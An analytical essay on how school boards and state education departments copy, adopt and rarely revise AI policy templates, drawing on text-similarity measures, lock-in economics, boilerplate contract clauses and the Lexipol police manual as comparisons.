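Tying local policies to state guidance may also make it harder for boards to adopt a policy and never revise it. Maryland's education department must update its guidance regularly, so a district whose policy has to match the guidance could fall out of line by leaving its policy unchanged. Bushweller (2025) observes in *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* that a policy approved one year will probably need updating the next. Ohio's deadline makes no provision for updates. Tennessee's law does slightly more by requiring boards to resubmit their policies every July, but they can submit the same one.

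A West Virginia bill goes furthest. The state board of education would write model policies, which would apply automatically, without a vote by the local board, to any district that had not adopted a compliant policy of its own by July 2027.

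## How much text is copied and what the copies leave out

Much of the evidence of copying comes from people's impressions, such as the memo reporting that many Tennessee districts adopted their association's template unchanged. Comparing the texts gives firmer evidence. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Washington compared the AI guidance that state education departments give to schools. Most of the states cited the same template and a few copied it, but otherwise the documents overlapped more in subject than in wording.

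### How to measure copying

The simplest method is to count the word sequences that two texts share. Suppose two districts adopt these invented rules:

- Rule A: Teachers may not use detection software as the only evidence of cheating.
- Rule B: Teachers may use detection software as the only evidence of cheating.

A program lists every run of three consecutive words in each rule, beginning with "teachers may not" for Rule A and "teachers may use" for Rule B. Rule A has 12 words and ten runs, and Rule B has 11 words and nine runs. The rules share the same nine words from "use" to "cheating", which contain seven runs.

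Jaccard similarity turns the count into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both lists. The two rules share seven of their 10 + 9 − 7 = 12 distinct three-word runs, so their similarity is 7/12, or 0.58. The score depends heavily on how many words are in each run.

| Length of run | Runs in Rule A | Runs in Rule B | Shared | Jaccard similarity |
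|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| 3 words | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| 5 words | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 10 words | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 |

Two people writing separately will often use the same three words in a row but hardly ever the same ten, so a shared ten-word run is good evidence of a common source. But small edits easily break these runs, and here deleting one word reduces the ten-word score to zero, although almost everything else is the same.

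Word counts also miss paraphrase. "Staff cannot rely on an AI detector alone to prove plagiarism" means much the same as Rule A but shares no three-word run with it. Sentence embeddings can catch such cases. A language model converts each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. They multiply the numbers in matching positions, add the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. For the invented two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each arrow has a length of 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

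A school board would have to read the rules to learn that Rule B permits exactly what Rule A forbids, because none of these scores shows it. An embedding comparison would probably score the two as similar, since they cover the same subject in nearly the same words.

### Copies of one template

Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, used both methods on the latest guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The 36 documents total 1,539 pages, ranging from two pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois. Nearly all of the text is guidance, although the researchers also collected the model policies that some states issued alongside it. The lead researcher helped write Washington State's guidance, one of the most cited documents in the collection.

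The most influential template came from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative launched in 2023 with help from Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. TeachAI publishes a toolkit with template guidance for education authorities. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI and 28 cite the US Department of Education. Only FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records, is cited by more, at 29.

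Most of the 28 states that cite TeachAI did not copy it. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The other 25 may have taken an idea from it or only listed it as a resource. Counting citations alone would not distinguish Wyoming from a state that linked to TeachAI once in a footnote.

Across the documents, Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 practically identical sentences (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). The phrases overlap, so a copied 100-word passage contains 91 of them, and about 70 such passages would produce the whole total. Those passages would come to around 7,000 words, or perhaps 15 of the 1,539 pages. Some matches may also be passages that two states quoted from the same statute. Heavy copying therefore seems to be confined to a few documents.

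A template can also reach districts indirectly. The Utah State Board of Education (2026) has a framework on AI for students, staff and school communities. After a 2026 law set new requirements for classroom technology, the state board also drafted a model policy for districts. If the drafters drew on the state's existing guidance, some of TeachAI's wording could end up in the rules of a district whose own board has never heard of TeachAI.

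### What states take from one another

States seldom build on one another's work. Memon and colleagues counted 61 cases in which one state's document cites another state, out of 1,260 possible pairings. In 53 of them, the document only refers readers to the other state's work in a footnote or a list of resources. The other eight are adoptions, in which a state took something specific and acknowledged it. For instance, Wisconsin presents some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington. Fifteen of the 36 states cite no other state.

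States that published early received most of the citations, especially Oregon (August 2023) and North Carolina and Washington (both January 2024). But only four states cite California, even though it published just a month after Oregon.

A policy can borrow an idea without copying the text around it. North Carolina and Ohio both built on Washington's "Human-AI-Human" model, and the same phrase appears in Minnesota's Policy 625. A search for long shared passages could easily miss that connection.

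The sources cited in the guidance differ a good deal from state to state. The 36 documents cite 328 distinct sources, and two-thirds of these (219) are cited by only one state. For each pair of states, Memon and colleagues divided the number of sources that both cite by the number that at least one cites, which is Jaccard similarity again. The average was 0.13. Two states that each cite 19 sources, the median number, would score about 0.13 if they shared four or five.

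The figure is low, but two states that each picked 19 sources at random from the 328 would share only about one and score around 0.03. Most of the overlap beyond chance comes from federal laws and a small group of nonprofits. After TeachAI, the nonprofits that states cite most are Code.org and Digital Promise, with 16 states each. Both helped write TeachAI's toolkit, so a state that cites all three has consulted fewer independent opinions than its list of sources suggests.

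Neighbouring states' sources were no more alike than those of distant states. By contrast, DellaVigna and Kim found that nearby states still influence one another's laws. The lack of a regional pattern in the sources makes sense if education departments were reading the same national organisations' websites.

### Alike in topics more than in rules

The states' guidance documents are most alike in the topics they cover. Data privacy, academic integrity and bias in algorithms each appear in 35 of the 36. The exception, New Jersey's three-page document, covers none of them. Only a few have similar wording, and the documents share a small core of sources.

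The study did not measure whether the rules themselves are alike. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it mentions data privacy as a concern. A state that forbids teachers from pasting student records into a chatbot and a state that advises them to think about privacy would both count as a yes.

The study also compared only the latest version of each document, so it cannot show whether the documents have become more alike. Nearly three-quarters of the documents have no version history, which makes it hard to trace how they changed.

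National AI strategies show a similar mixture. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 71 of 74 national strategies support AI research and 68 support the ethical use of AI. Agreement was much weaker on human rights and on involving the public in decisions. Faveri and Bhasin describe this as divergence within convergence, where governments adopt the same general language but choose different ways to act on it.

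### Similar texts without borrowing

Faveri and Bhasin warn that similar policies may be independent responses to the same problem. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. It compares public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. Das and Guha identified 23 kinds of information that a register might include, such as a system's purpose or legal basis, and recorded which ones each register had.

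Across 120 pairs of registers, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.53. Comparing this with the figure for the states' sources, which is a quarter as large, is misleading because there are far fewer fields than sources to choose from. A typical register had about 12 of the 23 fields, and two random sets of 12 fields would share about six and score roughly 0.35.

Part of the remaining similarity comes from the subject. Every register lists the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, because a register would be useless without them. If governments were copying one another, registers started at about the same time might be more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other scored slightly higher than pairs further apart, at 0.54 against 0.50, but the difference could easily be chance. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most similar pair, at 0.85, but the next most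 similar pair was Mexico's register and a European one.

Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone does not prove borrowing. To show how a design spread, researchers need evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as a shared template, technical help or membership in the same professional network. Wyoming's text meets that standard because it matches a template that TeachAI published for others to use. The fact that two states both tell teachers to protect student data is not enough to show borrowing.

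### What the guidance leaves out

Half of the 36 documents discuss deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Only eight (22%) discuss AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or confidant. If copying caused these omissions, they should be most common in the states that copied. But Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah all cover deepfakes, and West Virginia also covers companions. Three documents are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that TeachAI's template kept these subjects out.

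The date of a document matters more. Of the nine documents dated 2026, six discuss AI companions, compared with two of the other 27. Most states that omit the subject probably wrote their guidance before it attracted much attention and haven't updated it since. In those cases, the omission comes from not updating the guidance, which can also happen when a state writes its own text.

Some of the apparent omissions may be passages the researchers missed, since it is harder to confirm that a 400-page document never mentions something than to find a mention. Two researchers read every document and settled their disagreements, then ran an AI model over the collection as a check. The model's answers differed from theirs on 145 of 1,080 questions, and on review they decided that the model was right in 60 cases. For example, both researchers had missed a passage in Delaware's guidance about using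 AI to impersonate people.

More than four-fifths of the documents address families, but none lists a parent as a contributor. Only five list students, and 15 list teachers. The 22 documents with credits name 565 people, most of whom work for schools or state education departments. Another 14 documents have no credits, so some parents may have helped without being named.

States' own circumstances explain little about what their guidance covers. Memon and colleagues made 16 comparisons, including whether states with more rural residents were more likely to discuss rural schools. The states that discussed them had somewhat smaller rural populations, though the difference could be chance. Spending per pupil and the parties' strength in the legislature made no clear difference either.

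The exception was Native American enrolment. In the five states whose guidance addresses tribal communities, including Montana, New Mexico and Oklahoma, the median share of Native students was 10.3%, compared with 0.4% elsewhere. With only 36 documents, the other comparisons could have missed modest effects, but they show no sign of the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found in the spread of state laws.

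### Premature convergence, or shared law and shared ignorance

The near-unanimity on privacy reflects existing federal law rather than premature convergence. FERPA protects student records, and COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, limits what companies may collect from young children. A state that tells schools to obey these laws has not chosen an untested approach. Plagiarism rules are also much older than chatbots, so guidance on academic integrity had existing rules to build on.

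Personalised learning, in which software adapts lessons to each student, is a better candidate. 86% of the documents cite it as a use of AI in schools. Memon and colleagues found that states used it to argue for bringing AI into classrooms but gave no examples of software that does it. In September 2026, Gaines (2026) reported in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy to guide* that research on how AI can help students was still extremely limited, so most states had endorsed this benefit before anyone had established it.

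Memon and colleagues attribute this mainly to states relying on outside organisations for expertise, rather than to direct pressure from companies. They worry that this reliance lets outsiders promote AI tools before anyone asks whether schools have the staff and equipment to use them well. The concern is reasonable, since technology companies fund Code.org. But a sentence praising personalised learning does not oblige a district to buy anything, and a state can delete it without retraining teachers. The wording would matter more if districts signed contracts because of it.

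The gaps over AI companions look more like shared ignorance than an agreement to leave the subject out, because most states had not considered it. The study also does not settle whether states have converged on rules too early, because it did not compare the rules. A better test would apply several policies to the same case and see whether the results match.

### Universities and the same fifteen cases

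In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) ran such a test on Australian universities. They make a useful comparison because universities mostly write their own AI policies, with fewer central templates to draw on than schools have. Poudyal invented 15 cases of students using generative AI and worked out what the published rules of 20 universities implied for each. The table shows the results for five cases.

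| What the student does | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds sources with AI and checks them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Uses AI for an outline and discloses it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Has AI rewrite the student's own sentences and discloses it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Includes references that AI made up | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses AI for an outline when the assignment bans AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

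The universities disagreed most about AI that rewrites a student's sentences. Some forbid AI unless a teacher allows it, while others allow it if the student discloses it, and both positions are coherent. They agreed completely when an assignment banned AI. Most had no answer on using AI to find sources, and they shared this gap even though they were writing their own rules.

A default rule made a large difference. The binding policies of Curtin University and RMIT University do not mention generative AI. Curtin's guidance adds that students need written permission to use it, which left only one of the 15 cases without an answer. RMIT's guidance refers students to their course instructions but has no rule for when there are none, and ten cases had no answer. For anyone drafting a template, one short sentence on what applies when nobody has decided may be more useful than several pages of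 principles.

A second reader, who did not see Poudyal's classifications, agreed with only 57% of them in a sample of 75. Most disagreements were over whether a rule clearly or only possibly prohibited something, or whether it gave permission or left the matter open. This difficulty limits how precisely anyone can measure whether two policies have the same rules, and students and teachers presumably face it too.

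American universities' AI policies are similar in tone. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, analysed AI policies from 130 universities and found that 95% used weak words such as "may" and "can" more often than strong ones such as "must" and "prohibited". Most policies were mildly positive about AI. Such caution can spread without a template, because every university was facing a new technology with little evidence to go on.

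Manikonda and Outlaw also used sentence embeddings, but to compare business schools' AI policies with those of their universities. Only eight business schools had a separate policy, and six of these differed from the university's. The schools wrote more about tools and teaching, and the universities more about data security and purchasing. Two AI policies at the same institution can therefore differ because they serve different purposes, which a similarity score does not show.

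### What Montana's boards did with the boilerplate

Montana has no adoption mandate, so a school board can take as much or as little of its association's AI text as it likes. The Montana School Boards Association shared model policies with districts to coincide with state guidance announced in the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Superintendent Hedalen Announces Release of New AI Guidance for Montana’s K–12 Schools* (2025), dated 14 October. The following January, the Montana Board of Public Education's *AI in Education Resolution* (2026) encouraged districts to use the state's guidelines but did not require them to.

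Some boards had already acted. The Flathead Beacon, a newspaper in the north-west of the state, reported that Kila School had revised its rules on computer use the week before. The new clause forbids students to use AI for academic dishonesty without their teacher's authorisation. Six other districts in Flathead County also had AI clauses, which were either much like Kila's or part of their discipline policies. These short clauses cover little besides cheating. They may be alike because they draw on the same older text, or because the districts were all worried about essays.

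Other districts wrote their own guidance. Helena Public Schools' *HPS AI Suggestions* (September 2025) gives teachers recommendations that reflect Montana's broad definition of personal information, which covers students' work. Teachers therefore have to be careful with an unsigned essay as well as a class list. Any vendor that receives such information must sign a privacy agreement with the district, even if its product is free. The Belgrade School District produced a full guidebook, which also refers to Montana law. A national template would have to leave such details for local people to add.

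GovTech found three districts considering the association's text in June 2026. Stevensville, a small district, was the most deliberate of them. It set up an AI task force that included students and parents, according to Frontier Learning Lab's *Beyond the Book*. The members read a book together and met regularly to write a school policy and classroom guidelines, which they planned to revisit. No state's credits record parents' involvement in drafting.

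Missoula's draft bars staff from entering students' names, grades or other identifying information into AI tools, according to *Idaho just made AI policy mandatory for schools*, a post by K12MT, a company that runs IT systems for schools. In a later post, *Does Your Montana District Need a Formal AI Policy Yet?* (2026), K12MT says most Montana districts have not worked through the association's language. The company sells policy support and has reason to stress how much work remains, but its account fits the slow pace that GovTech reported.

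K12MT also explains that the association kept its text broad so that boards would not have to rewrite it whenever a vendor added a feature. Broad wording is easy to copy exactly because it gives boards little to dispute. If many Montana boards eventually adopt the text unchanged, a computer comparison will show near-total reuse, but the decisions that matter to teachers, such as which tools they may use and for what, could still differ between districts.

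## Why an adopted template can be hard to replace

A Montana school board that adopts its association's model AI policy this year can vote for a different one next year, but the vote may be the easiest part of the change. By then the district may have trained its staff on the old policy and signed contracts that depend on it. Neighbouring districts may use it too, which can be a reason to keep it even if another policy is better. Economists call this effect increasing returns, and the best-known theory of lock-in starts from it.

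### Arthur's model with two templates

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half the other. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds example numbers, which Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* sets out in a table. The same numbers can be applied to two AI policy templates.

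Suppose half of all school boards value template A at 10 and template B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each board that adopts a template adds 0.1 to its value for the boards that choose later. A board that prefers B will therefore choose B as long as

10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) > 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A),

which is true until A leads by 20 adopters. At a lead of exactly 20 the two templates are worth the same to this board, and beyond that A is worth more.

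| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to a board that prefers B | Value of B to that board | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 14 | B |
| 60 | 45 | 14 | 14.5 | B |
| 70 | 45 | 15 | 14.5 | A |

Once either template leads by more than 20 adoptions, every board chooses it, whichever template the board prefers. Each new adopter widens the lead, so no later board has a reason to choose the other. Before that point, A's lead goes up by one whenever a board that prefers A arrives and down by one whenever a board that prefers B arrives. Because the two kinds of board are equally common, the lead changes like a running tally of coin tosses, and nobody could predict the winner from the boards' preferences. One template gets 21 ahead after 441 adoptions on average (21 × 21), but a run of similar boards near the start can produce that lead much sooner.

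Without the 0.1, a board that prefers B gets 10 from B and 8 from A, whether A is ahead by 20 adopters or 2,000, so it always chooses B. Over time, each template ends up with about half of the boards, and neither locks in.

In this example the winning template is no worse than the loser. Arthur also described a case in which everybody ends up worse off. All boards have the same preferences, and the first adopter gets 10 from A but 4 from B. Each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B. Every board chooses A, because none wants to be the first to take B. If they had all chosen B, a board with 90 boards ahead of it would have got 31, compared with 19 from A. A short template that is easy to adopt could beat a more demanding one in this way, even if the demanding one would have improved faster with use.

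Liebowitz and Margolis objected that people can often foresee such a trap. The owner of B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Similarly, a union or advocacy group with a rival template could offer free legal help to the first districts to adopt it. But issuers usually give their templates away, so they would have no later profit to cover the cost. They also may not know which text will improve with use. Puffert points out that the cases economists cite usually involve this kind of ignorance about the future.

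Arthur's model leaves out switching, the option that matters most to a school board. Each user chooses once, permanently, so the model explains why newcomers follow the leader but not why a board that regrets its choice stays. Even if switching were free, such a board might still stay. Suppose template A has 300 boards and template B has 100, and each board benefits from all the current users of its template. A board that prefers B's text gets a benefit of 38 from A and 20 from B, so it stays with A. Moving would leave it better off than it is now only if about 180 other boards moved too. No single board could arrange that, but an association that serves all 400 is well placed to do so.

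### What adopters gain from sharing a text

The lead a template needs to become hard to replace depends on how much each adopter adds to its value. The results below use the same starting values of 10 and 8.

| Value added by each adopter | Lead at which every board chooses the same template | Average number of adoptions before that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | – |
| 0.01 | 201 | About 40,000 |
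| 0.1 | 21 | 441 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

A policy on how staff may use AI probably belongs near the top of this table. If the next district also forbids teachers to paste student records into a chatbot, this district's records are no safer. Sharing the text does bring some gains, such as joint training sessions and neighbours who can answer questions about it. But if each adopter adds only 0.01, lock-in takes about 40,000 adoptions, roughly 16 times the number of municipalities in Pennsylvania. Something else would have to keep such a policy in place.

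A form for vendors is different because a company can fill in the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet once and send it to every government that asks. A company may not bother to complete a form for one city but probably will for a hundred, so a city that writes its own form with better questions may get fewer answers. The coalition's vendor agreement has a similar effect, because a company whose lawyers have accepted a clause for one city can accept it for the next without starting again. These shared documents are the most likely to become locked in, but by 2025 vendors had completed so few fact sheets that the process had hardly begun.

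Railways have had the same problem. Over half of the world's routes use a track width of 4 feet 8.5 inches, which the engineer George Stephenson brought from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had trained. Puffert reports that most engineers have favoured wider tracks. But a new line gains a great deal if its trains can run onto the neighbouring line, so builders nearly always copied its width. A staff-use policy is closer to a railway that connects to no others, which could use any width.

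Shared equipment is especially hard to replace if it has many owners. British railways kept using small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%, according to research that Puffert cites. Collieries and other customers owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the old wagons soon disappeared. A vendor form used by hundreds of agencies also has many owners, so it may be hard to replace unless the coalition can act for all of them.

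### How long bad contract clauses last

Lawyers reuse contract clauses much as districts reuse policies. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, distinguish two advantages of a widely used clause. Learning benefits come from past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on the wording, and investors know what it means. Network benefits come from future use, because as long as other firms keep the clause, courts will go on interpreting it and lawyers can give cheaper and better advice about it. A firm that writes its own clause may get one that suits it better, but it gives up most of these advantages.

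A school district gets some learning benefits from a template, especially if other districts have already found the confusing parts. It probably gets few network benefits, because courts are unlikely to interpret many school AI policies. A city could get both kinds of benefit from the clauses in its contracts with AI companies.

Kahan and Klausner describe three ways a standard clause can be a poor one. Business may change around a clause that was good when lawyers wrote it. The clause may be poor from the start. Or it may suit most firms but spread to others that need something different. In related work, they concluded that some standard protections for bondholders against takeovers were poorly designed. According to *The Strategy of Boilerplate*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, their example was a right to sell the bond back at face value. If interest rates have fallen since the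 bond was issued, a sound bond is worth more than face value, so selling it back at that price leaves the holder with a loss.

A lawyer may also prefer the standard clause to protect their own reputation. Clients can rarely judge drafting, so they judge lawyers by how their contracts turn out. A custom clause might serve the client better on average but with a wider range of outcomes, and a cautious lawyer may not want that risk. Kahan and Klausner offer this as a hypothesis and don't say how common it is. It seems likely to apply to superintendents too, because a failed AI policy is easier to defend if the district used the association's text than if it wrote its own.

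The best-known example of a harmful clause that lasted is the pari passu clause in government bonds. The clause (Latin for "on equal footing") ranks a bond equally with the government's other debts of the same kind. In September 2000, a Brussels court took this to mean that Peru could not pay its favoured creditors unless it also paid a proportionate share to a hedge fund, Elliott Associates. Peru settled because it feared the order would force it to default. On this reading, one investor who rejects a debt restructuring can block payments to everyone who accepted it.

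*The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, by Gulati and Scott, draws on more than 200 interviews to explain why lawyers kept putting the same clause in new bonds. Most of such a contract is copied from earlier deals, and the lawyers followed one another, although they respected the few who didn't.

From 2011, courts in New York also read the clause in a harmful way, which put a market worth trillions of dollars at risk. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful revisions did not begin to appear until late 2014. Before then, issuers sold trillions of dollars' worth of bonds with the uncorrected wording. The harmful reading lasted until December 2016, when the New York judge who had first adopted it ruled that paying some creditors and not others does not by itself breach the clause (Blakemore and Lockman 2017, *Pari Passu Undone*).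 The ruling helped countries whose bonds still had the old wording, which revising the standard text could not have done. Revising a template likewise does not change the copies that boards have already adopted.

These were expensive contracts with skilled lawyers on both sides, and the correction still took about three years. The comparison with templates is imperfect, though, because a school board can amend its policy alone, while a government needs its investors' consent to rewrite a bond. A government also has to explain any change in a familiar clause to investors, and a school board has no similar audience.

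*Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), a later preliminary study of a clause in company deals, suggests that the key to getting lawyers to change a standard clause is an industry-wide event that shows them others are about to change it too. An association can create such an event by announcing a new version. The study also gives some support to Kahan and Klausner's account of cautious lawyers, because revisions were more common in private company deals, where lawyers' interests are probably closer to their clients'.

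### What it costs one district to change

Other obstacles would exist even if a district were the only one using its text, and the most obvious is training. The economist Paul David used training to explain the survival of the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, which Puffert summarises, typing schools first taught eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners then chose the keyboard that offices had. Estimates of the advantage of the best alternatives range from a few percent to about 10%, which seems too little to justify retraining everyone.

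Even a short training session on a new AI policy can cost more than the policy saves. Suppose a district has 500 staff and a new policy requires an hour of training for each, at $50 an hour (these numbers are invented). The training costs $25,000. If the new policy saves $10,000 a year by reducing mistakes and wasted time, it pays for itself in two and a half years. But if AI tools change so much that the district needs another policy after two years, it loses $5,000. Rapid change can therefore make it sensible to keep a mediocre policy, even though each replacement would be an improvement. A small amendment that needs no retraining avoids this problem.

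David also stressed that parts have to fit together. Railways rarely replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to match the old ones. Similarly, besides the vendor agreements with risk tiers, a district may have a student handbook, a discipline code and a list of approved tools that all use its AI policy's terms. Changing the policy's categories means finding and changing every document that repeats them.

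Boards also have limited meeting time. They will rarely spend it on a lawful AI policy that has caused no visible trouble instead of on the policy updates that new laws require.

Legal protection gives boards a reason to keep a common template as well as to adopt it. A board that replaces the template has to be confident that its own wording is sound, and may have to convince a court or a parent. An Ohio district that drops the state's model can no longer be certain that its policy satisfies the statute, though gaps in the model can also create legal risk for districts that keep it.

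Finally, staff may not know why a clause is there. A new superintendent might find a rule against basing an investigation on AI-detection software alone, but no record that it was meant to prevent false accusations. The superintendent then cannot tell whether the rule still serves a purpose, so the cautious choice is to keep it. The pari passu clause had become what Choi and colleagues call a "black hole", wording that lawyers have repeated so often that neither side knows what it is for. Drafters' notes can help if the district keeps them when it adopts the text.

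Careless editing leaves another hazard. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes uncoordinated additions to standard bond contracts that have no effect for years, until one side in a dispute finds a use for them. Centennial's leftover reference to its deleted "AI Use Plan" has probably harmed nobody, but a parent could ask to see the plan.

### Why public bodies correct mistakes slowly

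The political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that increasing returns are at least as important in politics as in markets. It starts from four sources of increasing returns that Arthur had identified in technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from coordination, and expectations. Expectations matter because people back the option they expect others to choose. Oak Ridge did something similar when it delayed its formal policy until the Tennessee association published a model.

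Pierson argues that mistakes are also harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but a public body with a bad rule faces weaker competition and gets less clear information about what went wrong. Politicians have short time horizons, so they may avoid a change that costs money now and brings benefits after they leave office. Political institutions also usually protect existing rules, for example by requiring several votes to change them.

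Weak feedback is probably the biggest obstacle to replacing an AI policy. If students at one school learn less than students at another, the cause could be the AI rules, the teachers, the students' homes or many other things, so a board that wanted to replace a bad rule might not be able to identify it. Protections for existing rules matter less, because a school board can change its AI policy by its own vote, and New York City and Los Angeles have already reversed theirs.

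Pierson also answered Liebowitz and Margolis, whose argument relies on investors who can profit from backing a better option. He argued that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital for one. The same is largely true of a better AI policy, though some companies sell policy services to schools.

Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had come to cover almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns. For AI templates, it matters in practice whether an obstacle to replacement comes from increasing returns. One district can reduce ordinary obstacles, such as training, agenda time and forgotten reasons, on its own by, for instance, keeping its policy short and recording its reasons. Where the obstacle is the benefit of sharing a form or clause, districts need to respond jointly.

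### Lexipol and the police manual

American police departments have gone further than schools in relying on one supplier's text. Lexipol, a company founded in 2003, sells them a policy manual, updates and short daily training exercises. For their 2018 paper *Lexipol*, Eagly and Schwartz sent public records requests to California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments. They found that 83% were customers, and that the share was 95% among agencies with fewer than 100 officers that replied. By then, more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states used the company's products, up from about 40 in California when it began.

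Lexipol grew out of police agencies' demand for legal protection. A 1959 California law protected agencies from some claims over car chases if they had a written chase policy. Bruce Praet, a former police officer, wrote one, and in the late 1990s his law firm recommended it to the agencies it represented. He later wrote a full manual and then founded Lexipol with two partners. The company still sells its policies mainly as a way to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

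Several features of the product make it hard to leave. Manuals across California use the same numbers and titles, so Policy 310 always covers officer-involved shootings. The daily exercises take about two minutes and refer to the policy by number, and the company records which officers complete them. A county sheriff's office with about 50 deputies paid $8,600 for its first year, while an agency that wanted full help with the change could pay as much as $200,000. An agency that left would need another manual and new training to match it. Some agencies do leave, including the Long Beach police.

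Lexipol's subscribers can change any policy, and the company estimates that they alter about 20% of the text on average. It has not checked whether those changes affect the rules or only the wording. Subscribers also do not always know the reasons for the policies they adopt. Lexipol has guide sheets to help agencies decide what to customise, but its executives conceded that the sheets were a "well-kept secret" because they were hard to find online. A detective in Fontana, whose department subscribed, had never heard of them.

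Lexipol's influence became more controversial when governments tried to limit the use of force. *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2022) reports that the company was writing policies for more than 3,500 agencies. Lexipol had declined to adopt several common proposals, such as bans on chokeholds and shooting into cars, and a requirement that officers try to calm a situation before using force. It kept its policy close to the Supreme Court's 1989 standard, under which force must be "objectively reasonable" in the circumstances. Praet told a webinar that the company's policies rarely use the word "shall".

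When California considered a bill to allow deadly force only when necessary, Lexipol opposed it, and its leaders said they had helped add language that made it less strict. After the bill passed, the company told its subscribers that nothing had changed and that they could still rely on the Supreme Court's standard. The legislature and the state's police training commission thought the law did limit officers' powers. Departments that depended on Lexipol to keep their policies in line with the law were therefore getting advice from a company that had campaigned against it.

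Lexipol argued that officers need wide discretion and that strict rules could hurt agencies in court, and several police organisations also opposed the reforms. Eagly and Schwartz are critics of the company, but in 2018 they drew no conclusion about whether its policies were better or worse than those that departments wrote themselves. Their records show how widely Lexipol's text had spread and how the company responded to proposed reforms, but do not show that subscribers' officers used more force.

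How much of this applies to AI templates is open to dispute. As a company, Lexipol needs its subscribers to renew, and it defends its copyright, although police departments had long borrowed freely from one another's manuals. A school boards association writes for its member boards and does not stop a district from changing the text or passing it on. Its template also covers one subject, while a police manual covers nearly everything officers do, so a district could drop its AI template without touching the rest of its policies.

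The other objection is that Lexipol's central updates make policies easier to change. When the law changes, the company revises its text and an agency can accept the new version with a click, so hundreds of departments don't each have to notice the problem. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Lexipol changed its national policy to allow one type of neck hold only where deadly force is allowed. In states that banned the hold, such as California, its manual included the ban. A supplier can switch all its departments to a new text at once, whereas in Arthur's model a department that wants a different text has to wait for others to switch.

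That advantage also gives the supplier a great deal of control over which changes happen. Lexipol's subscribers could add a requirement to calm situations first, but they would have to write it themselves and keep it consistent with each update. Small departments had bought the manual partly because they could not do that work. A small school district whose association offers regular updates could be in the same position, able to correct a rule quickly if the association does but unlikely to correct it otherwise. The main difference is that a school board usually has to vote on each update, which slows good revisions but lets members ask what has changed.

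## How often AI templates are revised, rejected or replaced

School districts often follow guidance from state education departments, which have a mixed record of keeping it up to date. Of the 36 guidance documents that Memon and colleagues collected, 28% show a version history and 47% commit to a review cycle. The researchers sometimes could not tell when a state had released its guidance or last changed it.

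States revise their guidance more often than the 28% figure reflects. Oregon and California both first published guidance in 2023. Oregon's latest version dates from June 2026 and California's from January 2026, but neither state shows a version history. North Carolina and Washington, which first published theirs in January 2024, have also issued new versions. Montana announced its guidance in October 2025 and had a new version by August 2026.

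Delaware, Hawaii, Washington and Wisconsin have all committed to reviewing their AI guidance, but their latest versions still date from 2024. None of the four documents mentions AI companions, so they were probably due for an update, although reviewers may have found nothing to change. Guidance is also easier to revise than policies adopted by school boards, because a department can replace it without a board vote.

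### Two templates in California

California has two AI templates for schools, published a year apart. The California School Boards Association (CSBA) scheduled the first, Board Policy 0441, for its June 2025 packet of policy updates. CSBA's *The future of AI in schools* presents the policy as a foundation for boards and says they should decide how to define AI, who approves and monitors tools, and who handles complaints. It also lists nine related sample policies, on subjects such as homework, academic honesty, student records and employees' use of technology.

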